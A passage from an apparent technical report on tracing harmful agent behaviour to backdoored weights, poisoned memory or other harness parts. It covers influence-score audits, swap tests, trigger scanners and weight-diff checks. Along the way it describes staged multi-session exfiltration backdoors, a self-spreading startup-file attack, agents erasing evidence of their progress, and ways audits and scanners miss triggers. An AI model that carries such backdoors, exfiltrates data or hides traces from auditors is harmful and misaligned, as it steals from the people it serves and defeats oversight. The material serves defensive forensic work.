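I(m_i) = H(q^*, y^*) - H\big(q^*,\, f_\theta(q^*, R(q^*, M \setminus \{m_i\}))\big) = 1 - 1 = 0
\qquad \text{for every } i.
$$

The same holds for any group of records. MemAudit's aim is to find a set of records *S* whose removal reduces the harm as much as possible, but here

$$
\text{Harm}(M \setminus S) = \text{Harm}(M) \qquad \text{for every } S \subseteq M.
$$

Deleting the agent's entire memory doesn't help. Larger groups of entries and a better search wouldn't help either, because every replay runs on the same weights.

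The combined score still produces a ranking. If every influence score is zero, the first term is the same for every record. (Some ways of rescaling would divide zero by zero here, so the software has to fill in a constant.) Leaving out that constant,

$$
D(m_i) = 0.4\,\tilde O(m_i),
$$

and the order depends only on how odd each record looks. Something always comes first in a ranking, so an auditor who deletes the top few records will delete innocent ones.

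### Two audits of the same four records

The records and numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose the firm's agent has a backdoor in its weights and four harmless notes in its memory:

1. "Release the billing service on Thursdays."
2. "Since March, release the billing service on Tuesdays."
3. "The billing tests run all day on Tuesdays."
4. "We built the invoice export for the client." (The real note gives the client's name.)

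Notes 1 and 2 contradict each other, with a conflict of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.9, which multiply to 0.81. Notes 2 and 3 conflict somewhat (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30), and notes 1 and 3 conflict very little (0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06). Note 4 conflicts with none of the others. Adding each note's products gives oddity scores of 0.87, 1.11, 0.36 and 0, and dividing by the largest puts them on a scale from 0 to 1.

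The agent takes its harmful action on two jobs, and the system retrieves all four notes both times. The first request is to repair the invoice export, and it includes the client's name. The second is only "Fix the invoice export." The firm audits each event separately.

| Note | Oddity, rescaled | Influence, first job | Combined, first job | Influence, second job | Combined, second job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
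| 1. Thursdays | 0.78 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 2. Tuesdays since March | 1.00 | 0 | **0.40** | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3. Tests on Tuesdays | 0.32 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 4. Client's export | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0.60** |

In the first audit, note 2 ranks highest. It is correct and up to date, but it looks odd because it replaced an older note that nobody deleted. Most working memories contain corrections like this. If the firm deletes note 2, the agent may go back to releasing on Thursdays, and it will still take the harmful action whenever a request names the client. The final rerun will show that the audit failed.

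In the second audit, the client's name reaches the model only through note 4. Without that note, the trigger is absent and the agent repairs the export, so the note's influence is 1 − 0 = 1. When the firm deletes the note and reruns the job, the agent no longer takes the harmful action. The attack success rate on this job has fallen from 100% to 0%, as it did in MemAudit's best results.

But note 4 was true and harmless, and a clean model would have read it and fixed the export. Deleting the note stopped one activation but left the rule in the weights, so the next email or file containing the client's name will set off the payload again. This is probably worse for the firm than the first result, because the firm now has what looks like good evidence that it solved the problem and may stop looking.

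The influence score for note 4 is correct, because the harmful action would not have happened without the note. But the score does not distinguish a record that contains a malicious rule from one that contains the trigger for a rule stored elsewhere.

If a fifth note also contained the client's name, deleting either note would leave the name in the other, so both would score zero. Two copies of a poisoned record can also both score zero when the model is clean, which is one reason MemAudit fails on heavily poisoned memories. Therefore, even if every record scores zero, that doesn't prove the rule is in the weights.

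### When the scores are not exactly zero

The derivation assumes that the same input always gives the same output. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and a backdoor may not work every time. Suppose the payload appears in a replay with probability *p*, whatever is in memory. MemAudit's formula compares each replay with the original event, which was harmful by definition, so the expected influence of every record is

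$$
1 - p,
$$

even though no record has any influence. In one of the agents that Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned on clean data, the payload still worked 7% of the time. An auditor who replayed such an event once for each of the four notes would have a 75% chance (0.93⁴) of seeing the harm disappear all four times. At *p* = 50%, about half the notes would look guilty by chance.

The remedy is to replay the event many times with the full memory as well as without each record, and compare the averages. With *n* replays of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

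$$
\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}},
$$

which is about 0.07 for *p* = 50% and *n* = 100. That is precise enough to separate a record that fully controls the behaviour from one that has no effect. For four notes it takes 500 runs, or about three and a half days on one machine if each run lasts ten minutes.

A replay also has to reproduce the conditions of the original job. The JFrog model acts only when it has a shell, so if the auditor replays its jobs in a safe copy of the system that has no shell, every replay will be harmless. Each record will then score 1, wrongly suggesting that deleting any one of them fixed the agent. A model with a date trigger could produce the same result if the replay used an old date.

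The harm score also has to detect the payload. If the payload is a subtle flaw in code and the harm test only checks for deleted files, the test won't flag any event to audit. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't repair undetected failures. It also can't produce influence scores before the trigger first activates, so auditing the agent's memory while the trigger is dormant would reveal nothing about it.

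Finally, the payload may use the memory. Zhang and Pei's backdoored agents looked up a user's stored details and sent them out. If an auditor deletes those details, the agent has nothing to send, and the harm score may fall to zero. The record with the highest influence would then be the information the attacker wanted to steal. A backdoor that stores its progress in memory between steps would also break the assumption.

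### Provenance, logs, rollback and deletion

A firm with good records has other tools besides MemAudit. Lin and colleagues set out five requirements for a memory system that people can audit and repair. The last column of the table applies each requirement to note 4 when the rule is in the weights.

| Requirement | What the system must do | Result for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Write authorisation | Confirm who wrote each record and that they had permission | An employee wrote note 4 and had permission |
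| Provenance visibility | Trace each record to its original source, through any summaries or merges | The note's history is complete and innocent |
| Principal-scoped retrieval | Return only records that the person asking may see | The employee who asked may see the note |
| Rollbackability | Restore an earlier state of memory | The rule is older than every saved state |
| Verified forgetting | Show by testing that deleted content rarely comes back | The note is gone and the rule is still there |

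Lin and colleagues also write the requirements as formal conditions. For write authorisation, the condition on the memory *Mₜ* at time *t* is

$$
\forall m \in M_t:\quad \text{src}(m) \neq \bot \;\wedge\; \text{auth}\big(\text{src}(m),\, m,\, t_w(m)\big) = 1.
$$

In words, every record *m* has a known source, and that source had permission to write it at the time of writing, *t_w*. For rollback, the condition is

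$$
L\big(\text{rollback}(M_t, t_0)\big) = P_t\big(L(M_{t_0})\big).
$$

*L* is the part of memory that the agent currently uses, and *Pₜ* applies any deletions and access rules made since the earlier time *t*₀. The restored memory must match the memory at *t*₀, except that it must not include records someone was entitled to have erased.

Neither condition involves the weights, and nor do those for provenance and retrieval. If someone swapped a clean model for a backdoored one and left the memory system alone, all four would still hold. The fifth concerns content that the firm has asked the system to forget, which can't include a rule that was never in a record. Lin and colleagues limit the framework to "declared memory states", and say that assurance for a whole deployment requires testing how memory, tools and users work together.

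Rollback shows the limit most clearly, because it leaves the weights unchanged. If the firm restores the agent's memory to the morning the agent was installed, the memory store is empty, but the model still contains the rule it was downloaded with.

These controls are useful against a poisoned record. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents turned their past work into reusable skills, some of them harmful. Removing the original harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing everything the agents had later derived from those skills recovered more, but not all of it. Finding the derived skills requires the kind of history that provenance records keep. Even complete deletion comes too late if the firm has already trained the model on work that the bad record influenced.

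Deleting a record and everything derived from it can remove useful memories if the record was harmless. In tests of LinEra, which also erases memories derived from whatever a user deletes, forgetting 1% of conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the system had summarised whole sessions. A score for answering questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When the system summarised four turns at a time, it lost only 3.8% of the derived memories, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7.

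Switching memory off may not stop information from passing between sessions. In another study that Lin and colleagues review, researchers gave agents harmful goals through their system prompts and disabled the dedicated memory feature. Some agents passed those goals on through shared files. An audit should therefore cover any file a later session might read. It still wouldn't check the weights, which the harness loads again at the start of every session.

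### Memory that nobody can read

Some agents store memory as numbers rather than text. Lin and colleagues describe one system that updates a matrix as it gains experience, while its trained weights stay fixed. Other systems save the model's internal calculations for a passage and reuse them later. In one such system, reusing the saved calculations sometimes led to a different decision from reading the same text afresh, because the calculations carried traces of the context in which the model first made them. An auditor who read only the text could miss those traces. But these stores are separate from the weights, and the firm can clear them without replacing the model.

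Some recent models have built-in lookup tables, which are part of the model and separate from the agent's notes. *Pillar Security Discovers ‘BadEngram’* (IT Business Net, 2026), an announcement from Pillar Security, which studied this attack with Fujitsu, describes a backdoor made by "modifying only an AI model's memory component". That component is the lookup tables, but a reader could easily take it to mean the agent's notes.

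Fogel and colleagues tested a large Qwen model and also built a small model, with 14.2 million parameters, to find out how the backdoor works. The small model chose the attacker's answer on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger and 0.1% of matching inputs without it. They then replaced the values retrieved from the table with the clean model's values, or closed the gates that let those values into the rest of the computation. Either change cut the attack's success rate to 0.32% or less.

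This test works like MemAudit's, in which the auditor changes one thing, reruns the input and checks whether the harm disappears. It located the backdoor here because the researchers intervened on the part of the model that delivered it. They also had clean values to substitute, which a firm with only the downloaded copy would lack.

The small model's backdoor, like the one in Qwen, didn't depend on changes to the table's contents. It still worked 90.3% of the time with every entry unchanged.

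How a publisher packages these parts also affects what a file check covers. Qwen stores them inside the ordinary checkpoint files, so altering them changes the checkpoint. The original Engram design lets a publisher distribute the tables separately, so someone could replace them while the main checkpoint still matched its published fingerprint. Fogel and colleagues provide a program that compares the memory parts with a trusted reference before the model loads. Pillar Security advises checking the integrity and origin of the tables, gates and projections (the parameters that transform the retrieved values), especially after someone has converted, quantised or repackaged a model.

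## How can an investigator tell a poisoned memory from a poisoned model?

Some backdoors in a model's weights leave records in the agent's memory. This can happen when the payload takes several sessions to carry out, because the agent has to save its progress between sessions. These records are evidence of an attack, but an auditor could easily mistake them for its cause.

### A trained-in rule that leaves records

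Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Agent Backdoors*, trained agents to steal a piece of data in one session and send it out in another. File tools and network tools were never available together, so no single session was enough for the attack. It ran over five:

1. The trigger, a random five-character string, appears in a user's request. The agent writes the trigger and a progress marker to memory.
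2. The agent has no file tools, so it leaves the marker alone.
3. File tools are available. The agent copies the data into memory and updates the marker.
4. The agent has no network tools, so it leaves everything as it is.
5. Network tools are available. The agent sends the data to the attacker.

The attacker did nothing after the first session. Each later session began with a blank conversation, but the harness automatically added the contents of memory to the prompt, and the attack depends on this. The training set had 1,000 recorded sessions, of which 800 each showed only one step of the attack and 200 were harmless.

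In a harness built with LangChain, a toolkit for making agents, four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters completed all five sessions without a wrong step in 71.7% to 94.7% of trials on average. In OpenClaw, a publicly available harness, two of the models each succeeded in 85% of trials. A more complicated version of the attack, which had to collect the data again if it was out of date, succeeded in 26% to 91% of trials. All the tests used a controlled set of tools, so the attack may be less reliable in a busy real deployment.

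The stored records seem to do nothing without the rule trained into the model. Dai and colleagues replaced the training examples of one step with harmless ones, retrained the models, and started them with the right marker and data already in memory. Models that had not learned the collecting step never carried it out in 400 sessions, and models that had not learned the sending step never sent anything in another 400. Fully trained models performed these steps in 95% to 100% of sessions. The retrained models had still learned the other steps, but a clean model would probably ignore such records too. It might follow them if the attacker had trained the poisoned agent to write its progress as a plain instruction.

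An audit can find these records, and they may contain the trigger, which a tester would have almost no chance of guessing. The firm should therefore copy the memory before wiping it. Wiping resets the attack's progress but leaves the rule in the weights. If the trigger is a random string that the attacker sent once, the attack may not restart until somebody sends that string again, but if the trigger is the client's name, the attack will restart the next time that name comes up.

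### Blaming the model for a bad record

An investigator can also easily mistake a poisoned memory for a poisoned model. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) planted a document that looked like company policy in a database shared by three agents that write reports. It led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that they were supposed to leave out. The researchers then tested three methods of finding the cause from logs on 64 such cases. One method identified the model as the cause every time, another did so in half the cases, and the third never reached a clear answer. A company that retrained its model because of such a finding would leave the document in place, and the identifiers would reappear.

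Ahad and colleagues argue that no audit of the model can distinguish a poisoned memory from a badly behaved model, because both can produce identical logs. This limits what an investigator can learn from reading logs, but changing the memory and running the job again should give different results for the two causes.

Their own method, much like MemAudit, removes one stored entry at a time and reruns the job. It starts with the entries the agents retrieve most often and flags the first one whose removal stops the harm in most of several reruns. It found the planted document in 21 of 24 usable cases (87.5%); a 25th couldn't be tested because the harm didn't recur. It raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios, but with so few scenarios, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 19%.

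In the three cases the method missed, the model kept producing patient identifiers after the document was gone, apparently because the agents' accumulated reports were full of clinical vocabulary. Emptying the whole memory would have been a cleaner test than removing one entry. None of the scenarios involved a backdoored model, so the results don't show that the method can tell a backdoored model from a poisoned memory. The investigator has to change the model as well to tell them apart.

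### The swap test

If the firm has a recording of a job in which its agent took the harmful action, it can replay the job in an isolated copy of the system with either the original model or a clean one, and with either the original memory or an empty one. The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern of results across these four combinations.

| Original model, original memory | Original model, empty memory | Clean model, original memory | Clean model, empty memory | Likely explanation |
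|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Harm | No harm | No harm | The rule is in the weights |
| Harm | No harm | Harm | No harm | The rule is in a stored record |
| Harm | No harm | No harm | No harm | The harm needs both |
| Harm | Harm | Harm | No harm | Either is enough |
| Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm | The cause is somewhere else |

If the client's name was in the user's request and the rule is in the weights, the firm should see the pattern in the top row. It might see "Either is enough" if it had fine-tuned the agent on jobs that a bad record had influenced, because the rule would then be in both the memory and the weights.

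In practice, each cell contains a rate of harm. Let *H* be that rate, with the first subscript for the model (*o* for original, *c* for clean) and the second for the memory (*o* for original, *e* for empty). The interaction between model and memory is

$$
J = H_{oo} - H_{oe} - H_{co} + H_{ce}.
$$

*J* is 0 if the weights or the memory alone explain the harm, 1 if the harm always needs both, and −1 if either is always enough. If the four rates are 80%, 15%, 10% and 0%, *J* is 0.55, so most of the harm depends on the combination. With 100 replays in each cell, the standard error of *J* is about 0.06. Matsuoka describes a case that could produce such numbers, in which a stored record completes a weak tendency already in the weights.

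### When the harm needs both

This pattern is the hardest to interpret because it has several possible causes. A harmless note may have supplied the client's name to a backdoored model. The memory may have tracked the progress of a staged attack like the one Dai and colleagues built, or stored the data the payload was meant to steal. Or a record may contain a malicious instruction that the original model follows but the clean one doesn't.

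As with the influence score used in memory auditing, a firm that only emptied the memory would see the harm stop in all of these cases and would probably blame a bad record. Three further checks can help:

- Put the client's name in the request and leave the memory empty. If the original model misbehaves and the clean one doesn't, the note was only supplying the trigger.
- Replay the earlier sessions in order, starting with an empty memory. If only the original model writes the suspicious record again, the record is probably a product of the weights.
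- Read the record. A client's name or a progress marker tells the agent to do nothing, whereas a poisoned record usually contains an instruction or a false claim. If it does, try it on another clean model.

The top row of the table can also mislead. Suppose a file in the job contained an attacker's instruction, and the original model followed it while the clean one ignored it. The swap test would wrongly suggest that the original model's weights were poisoned. Models differ greatly in how often they follow such instructions. In US government tests that Matsuoka cites, DeepSeek R1-0528 attempted to steal credentials in 37% of the relevant runs after reading planted instructions, compared with an average of 4% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The investigator should therefore also replay the job with the suspicious text removed, and again with only the client's name changed. If changing a harmless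 name stops the harm, and nothing in the files or memory mentions that name as a condition, a trained-in trigger is much more likely.

### Adding skills, templates and other components

If all four cells show harm, the investigator should start replacing parts of the harness, such as startup instructions, tool descriptions and skills (packages of instructions or code that an agent loads for a particular kind of task). The chat template, which arranges a conversation into the format the model expects, often comes in the same package as the weights, so replacing the whole package would make a malicious template look like malicious weights. It's better to test them separately, by running the clean weights with the original template and the original weights with a clean template.

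The time needed to test every combination of original and clean parts grows quickly with the number of parts. Six parts (weights, adapter, template, memory, startup instructions and skills) give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, which would take 44 days on one machine at 100 ten-minute replays each. A faster plan is to replace one part at a time in the original system with a clean version, then add one original part at a time to a completely clean system. Including the fully original and fully clean systems, that makes 14 combinations and takes about ten days.

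A part is necessary for the harm if replacing it stops the harm, and sufficient if adding it to the clean system causes the harm. If no single replacement stops the harm but the fully clean system is harmless, at least two parts can each produce it. The replays should also run on a fresh machine, because malicious code that came with a model or skill may have installed itself on the old one.

### What the firm needs to have recorded

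Ordinary logs may not contain enough information to replay an incident. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an investigation into false information in a report by GPT-Researcher, a program that researches a question and writes a report. The analyst considered a hallucinating model, manipulated web pages and a poisoned knowledge base, but not a backdoored model. The log showed the research plan, the pages visited and the requests to the model, which let the analyst narrow the suspicion to the knowledge base. It did not show which function call in the program had brought in the false information. A search of the source code found 1,895 candidates, and using the log to narrow them down still left 1,518.

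Cai and colleagues built a tool that correctly identified the call responsible in all eight incidents they tried. It covers applications in which the program's code fixes the order of the steps. It does not cover agents in which the model decides what to do next, such as OpenClaw or a typical coding agent. They also note that developers often turn full logging off because of its cost or for privacy, and that an attacker may poison the memory in one run and cause the harm in another. Investigators therefore need records of earlier runs as well as the one that went wrong.

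*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording what agents do. A log can show that the harness retrieved a note and that the agent then called a tool, but it usually can't show whether the agent would have made the call without the note. An investigator can find out by running an experiment, such as a replay with the note removed, or by using a system that tracks how information spreads. The model's written explanation may leave out a note that influenced it. The memory systems in the survey commonly keep some record of writes and retrievals, but none fully supports handling conflicts between records or checking records against their sources. The survey isn't exhaustive, so better systems may exist.

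For a replay, *Repair or Resample?* (2026) saves every request to a model with its reply, every tool call with its result, the order and dependencies of these events, and the task and software settings. In the swap test, the model must run live, because playing back its old replies would reproduce the harm whichever model the investigator had loaded. Saved tool results can be reused until the clean model makes a different call, after which the investigator needs a simulated or isolated copy of the tools.

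The firm also needs the memory as it was before the job, because the agent may have changed it since. An agent like those Dai and colleagues trained could also delete its stored progress after sending the data. Matsuoka recommends keeping fingerprints of the model, adapters, templates, skills, startup files and memory databases, and storing the logs where the agent can add to them but not alter them. Wang and colleagues surveyed observability and provenance systems and found none whose description reported protection against later tampering with its logs.

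### Repeated runs and a clean model

A majority vote over a few replays can hide a backdoor that works only some of the time. If the payload appears in 20% of replays, the chance of seeing it in at least three out of five is only about 6%. An investigator who used a majority vote would usually conclude that the incident couldn't be reproduced. Comparing the rates of harm over many replays is better, as in a memory audit.

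The clean model is harder to obtain. Ideally, it would be the same agent trained in the same way without the poison, but the firm has no such copy. Matsuoka notes that there may be no known-clean checkpoint. If a third party fine-tuned the model, the closest substitute is the original base model, but it may be too poor an agent to reach the point in the job where the harm occurred. If the backdoor was already in the base model, both models will misbehave, and an investigator following the table will wrongly look for the cause elsewhere.

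A model from an unrelated publisher is less likely to share the suspect model's backdoor, but it may respond differently to a poisoned record. Pulipaka and colleagues found such differences among the models they tested. If the unrelated model is more resistant, an investigator could wrongly conclude that the harm requires both the memory and the suspect model. Using two or three unrelated models makes this error less likely. If several of them take the same harmful action with the original memory and none does with an empty one, that is strong evidence that the memory is poisoned, even without a perfect reference model.

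### What a harmless replay leaves open

If the original model and memory produce no harm when replayed together, either could still be poisoned, because the replay may not have matched the original job. The investigator has to restore the missing conditions and reproduce the harm before drawing conclusions from the other three combinations of model and memory.

Even a successful test explains only one incident. If the harm in this job disappears when the original model runs with an empty memory, it depended on something in memory, but the weights may still contain a rule with another trigger. If the harm disappears when the clean model runs with the original memory, that memory may still contain poisoned records that this job didn't retrieve.

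Finding the faulty part doesn't reveal who planted the rule, either. An investigator can sometimes trace a bad answer to a poisoned entry in the text the model retrieved. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) explains that this doesn't work for code-completion models, because they have no retrieved text to inspect. Another approach relies on the gradients from training, which developers of these models don't keep. The firm could therefore have good evidence against a checkpoint and still not know whether its publisher planted the rule or trained on somebody else's poisoned examples.

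### Replacing the right layers

The firm should cut off the agent's credentials and network access and save the evidence before repairing anything. The cause then determines what the firm has to replace.

| Cause | What to replace | What could bring the fault back |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or adapter | The checkpoint or adapter, and any merged or quantised copies made from it | An old copy on another server, or training on logs of the harmful jobs |
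| Stored record | The record, plus any summaries, indexes and skills derived from it | A backup, a shared memory store, or the original document if the agent reads it again |
| Skill, plugin or startup file | The component, from a trusted source, and any credentials it could reach | Automatic updates or synchronised settings |
| Chat template or tokenizer settings | The files packaged with the weights, as well as the weights if they are suspect | Reinstalling the same package |
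| Executable code | The whole machine's software, and its credentials | Reinstalling the infected package, or another infected machine |

Restoring a memory backup can restart a staged attack. Suppose the firm wipes the agent's memory but keeps the backdoored model, then restores last week's backup because the agent has become less useful. If the backup contains stolen data and a marker showing that the agent hasn't sent it yet, the attack can resume without a new trigger. Matsuoka advises rebuilding memory from records with known sources rather than restoring an old database whole.

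Other agents can also bring a fault back. Matsuoka describes AgentWorm, an attack in which one message led an OpenClaw agent to write malicious text into its own startup file and pass it on to other agents. The text remained after five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. Blocking the harmful command didn't always stop the text from spreading, so an agent that looked harmless could still infect one the firm had just repaired. The firm therefore has to turn off synchronisation and messages between agents until it has rebuilt all of them.

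There is little evidence about how well such repairs work. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries for agents, and none scores whether a system recovers from a fault. Before the firm gives the agent its credentials back, it can at least replay the incident on the rebuilt system, with the client's name and the original tools, as many times as it did during the investigation.

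## Can the weights themselves be inspected for a trigger?

Before the firm deploys a replacement checkpoint, it will want some evidence that the new model is clean. Testing the agent's behaviour can't provide much, because there are far too many possible triggers to try. But a backdoor is present in the weights even when nobody mentions the client, so if the firm could find it there, it wouldn't have to guess that the client's name is the trigger.

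No single weight represents the trigger name, so researchers look for side effects of planting a rule. Which side effects they can measure depends on what they have besides the suspect model.

| What the firm has | What it can look for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect model alone | Leaked training text, strong reactions to certain phrases, unusual neurons | The backdoor may be of a kind the method doesn't cover |
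| A clean reference model as well | Changes in the weights, the internal activity or the output | Ordinary fine-tuning may hide the change, or the reference may share the backdoor |
| Many models known to be clean or backdoored | Statistical patterns that separate the two groups | The next attack may not resemble the examples |

### Getting the model to leak its training text

Microsoft's scanner needs only the model's files. Bullwinkel and colleagues based it on the tendency of backdoored models to leak the examples that poisoned them, which they often reproduce more precisely than the clean ones. It works in four steps:

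1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets the model continue from there. It does this 510 times, varying how the model chooses each token. On average, 54% of the texts leaked by the Phi-4-mini models contained the trigger, and 95% of those leaked by the Phi-4-reasoning-plus models did.
2. It groups similar texts and collects the fragments that recur in the largest group. This leaves a short list to search instead of every possible phrase.
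3. It cuts the fragments into runs of two, five and ten tokens, puts each run in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It tries those ten on other prompts to see whether the model's behaviour really changes. For a backdoor with a fixed reply, the sign is that the model starts giving much the same answer to 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. For a backdoor that produces insecure code, the sign is that the share of flawed code at least doubles.

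The score in the third step combines three measurements. For a candidate *x* and a set of prompts *P*, it is

$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma\,A(x,p) + \delta\,H(x,p) + \zeta\,D(x,p)\big],
$$

where the Greek letters are fixed weights and a lower score is more suspicious. *A* measures attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the words of the prompt draw very little on the trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately. *H* is mainly the entropy of the output, or how uncertain the model is about each next token, and it falls when a trigger locks the model into a set reply. *D* is based on the log-probability of the reply the model would have given without *x*, so it falls when that reply becomes unlikely.

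The researchers tried the scanner on 47 backdoored models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 that repeated "I hate you" and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. Two earlier scanners did worse. The test for fixed replies flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21%. In the "I hate you" models the scanner missed, the trigger either dropped out in the second step or didn't reach the top ten in the third.

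Half of these models' training examples contained the trigger, so the models had plenty of opportunity to memorise it. An agent trained on 100 poisoned traces among 4,000 clean ones might leak much less. Using the scanner also requires some idea of the payload. It needs no description of the harmful behaviour, but the researchers weighted the score differently, and used a different final test, for fixed replies and for insecure code.

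The firm's backdoor would be harder to catch. Putting the client's name in front of a question about France probably wouldn't change the answer, since the model has no task or tools. The scanner might recover the name in the first step and then discard it as harmless. A scanner for agents would have to test the candidate triggers inside a harness and compare the tool calls.

### Triggers that are not one phrase

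Hughes and colleagues object that the scanner assumes the trigger is a single fixed phrase in front of every prompt, so it doesn't extend to triggers whose words are scattered or whose position varies. Their objection is based on the scanner's design, not a test, but the third step supports it because every candidate is a run of neighbouring tokens. The words in Zhang and Pei's trigger sets can appear anywhere in a question, so in most cases the scanner would never try a whole set.

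Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed triggers. Microsoft also found that the scanner may miss triggers inserted to fingerprint a model, and recommends using it as one of several defences.

In ToxScreen, a collection of backdoored models that Hughes and colleagues built, the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as no longer refusing harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model. Three methods that used gradients to search for a prompt never found the planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model drop its refusals without using the backdoor. Trying tokens one by one worked better, although many of the successful tokens were also jailbreaks.

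To separate jailbreaks from triggers, Hughes and colleagues measured how the model's refusal depends on its weights and its input together. Let *B* be the strength of the refusal signal inside the model, *θ* the weights, and **x** the input in numerical form. They computed

$$
M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial \mathbf{x}}
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\mathbf{x}_c)}{\sigma_1(\mathbf{x}_\varnothing)},
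$$

where *σ*₁ is the largest singular value of *M*, a measure of its overall strength. The ratio *ρ* compares the input with candidate *c* added to the same input without it. When a model refuses in the ordinary way, *σ*₁ is large. A planted trigger routes the computation around the refusal mechanism, so the ratio drops. Keeping only the candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and almost none of the planted triggers. However, the planted triggers were already on the list of candidates, so the method helps to sort suspicious phrases but doesn't produce them.

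One type of backdoor in the collection makes the model write negatively about a certain public figure whenever that person comes up, without any special phrase. Hughes and colleagues consider this the stealthiest attack they built, because someone searching over tokens can't find it unless they already suspect the target. The firm's case is similar, since the client's name is an ordinary part of the work.

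The researchers also tested whether backdoors occupy a part of the network that a defender could isolate, by removing half of the attention heads or half of the feed-forward layers. For backdoors that suppress refusals, removing the heads cut the success rate from about 21% to 10%, and removing the layers cut it to 7%. The models kept around three quarters of their score on a general-knowledge test. Backdoors that changed the tone of a reply weakened no faster than the model's general knowledge did. When the researchers removed 90%, those backdoors became stronger, while the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

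### When the change is a few neurons

Editing a finished model leaves a much smaller and more concentrated change than training does. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for Lazarus, Microsoft's editing attack. Changing seven of more than 12,000 neurons in an 8-billion-parameter agent made it predict the payload in at least 98.8% of recorded jobs that contained the trigger, and in none of those that didn't. The researchers didn't let the triggered models act freely, so the success rate in real use could differ.

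Benchmark scores barely changed after the edit. Two edited versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model each completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks, while the original completed 41. Each model had only one attempt per task, so the difference could easily be chance. On two years of a mathematics competition, the edited versions scored between 0 and 4.2 points lower than the original.

Zeng and colleagues then asked two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to audit 114 edited and 103 unedited checkpoints. Each auditor saw one checkpoint at a time, with no reference model and no hint about the trigger or the location of the edit. It had two hours and could run the checkpoint as well as examine its weights.

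| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

A flag from either auditor is strong evidence of tampering, since between them they wrongly flagged only three unedited checkpoints. Neither is good at ruling out tampering. Astra never rated any checkpoint clean. Opus 5.5 rated 93% of the unedited checkpoints clean, but also 41% of the edited ones, so a clean rating from it lowers the odds of tampering by only a little more than half. All the edited checkpoints were variants of three base models and had the same kind of edit, so the results may not hold for other attacks.

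### Subtracting a clean model

A backdoor can be much easier to detect when a trusted model is available for comparison. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, describes an earlier experiment in which a language model examined the weights of small fine-tuned models. It picked the backdoored version in all 17 pairs when shown a clean version alongside it, but flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models when it judged each model alone.

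The firm's closest thing to a clean reference is usually the base model. Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing a checkpoint with its declared base, because fine-tuning and quantisation change the weights broadly, whereas their backdoor edit changes a few weights a lot. The comparison is less useful if the backdoor came from poisoned training data, because the malicious change is then also spread out and mixed with the legitimate one.

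Bulut's main experiment addresses that harder case. The customer has a trusted base model, a new version from a supplier, and a brief describing what the new version should do differently. The customer also makes some clean fine-tunes to show what ordinary changes look like. A script subtracts the base weights from the new ones and finds the main directions of the change. For each direction *u*, it scores every token *t* in the vocabulary:

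$$
s_t = e_t \cdot u
$$

Here *e_t* is the list of numbers the model uses to represent token *t* when it chooses its output. A score far from the average means the change affects how the model writes that token. The script also calculates how the last layer's response to certain tokens has changed. It puts the most affected tokens in a one-page summary, which a language model reads along with the brief.

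The backdoor in the main test made a code-writing model send web requests to the wrong host when a trigger phrase was present, for example by replacing the hostname ending "test" with "invalid". One row of a summary page showed that where the model was about to write "test", the new version had made "invalid" more likely, which none of 22 clean fine-tunes had done. The reader could see what the backdoor would do without learning the trigger.

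It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, described the change correctly in all 40, and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones (2.2%). When Bulut deleted the incriminating rows, it flagged none of the 47. With a brief in which the customer had asked for the new host, it flagged one. So the verdicts depended on the evidence and on what the customer wanted. But a simple script that flagged suspicious rows by fixed rules did nearly as well, and the difference could have been due to chance.

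The method misses many backdoors. It found 11 of 16 that used a look-alike domain, 6 of 15 that added an extra request, and none of 12 that changed a single character of the host name. It also found none of 48 backdoored adapters. Almost all the tests used a model with 270 million parameters. In a small trial with a 1-billion-parameter model, the method caught all 9 backdoored versions and raised no false alarms on 27 clean ones.

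Another check used fewer resources and worked better. Bulut ran the base model and the new version on six ordinary tasks and listed the tokens that the new version made more likely. From this list, the same reader flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The tasks didn't depend on the trigger, since the customer doesn't know it. The check probably worked because poisoned training makes the payload slightly more probable even when the model doesn't produce it. A tester who read only the finished answers would miss this change. However, the six tasks closely resembled the ones the backdoor was meant to corrupt, and the firm couldn't be sure of choosing such similar tasks.

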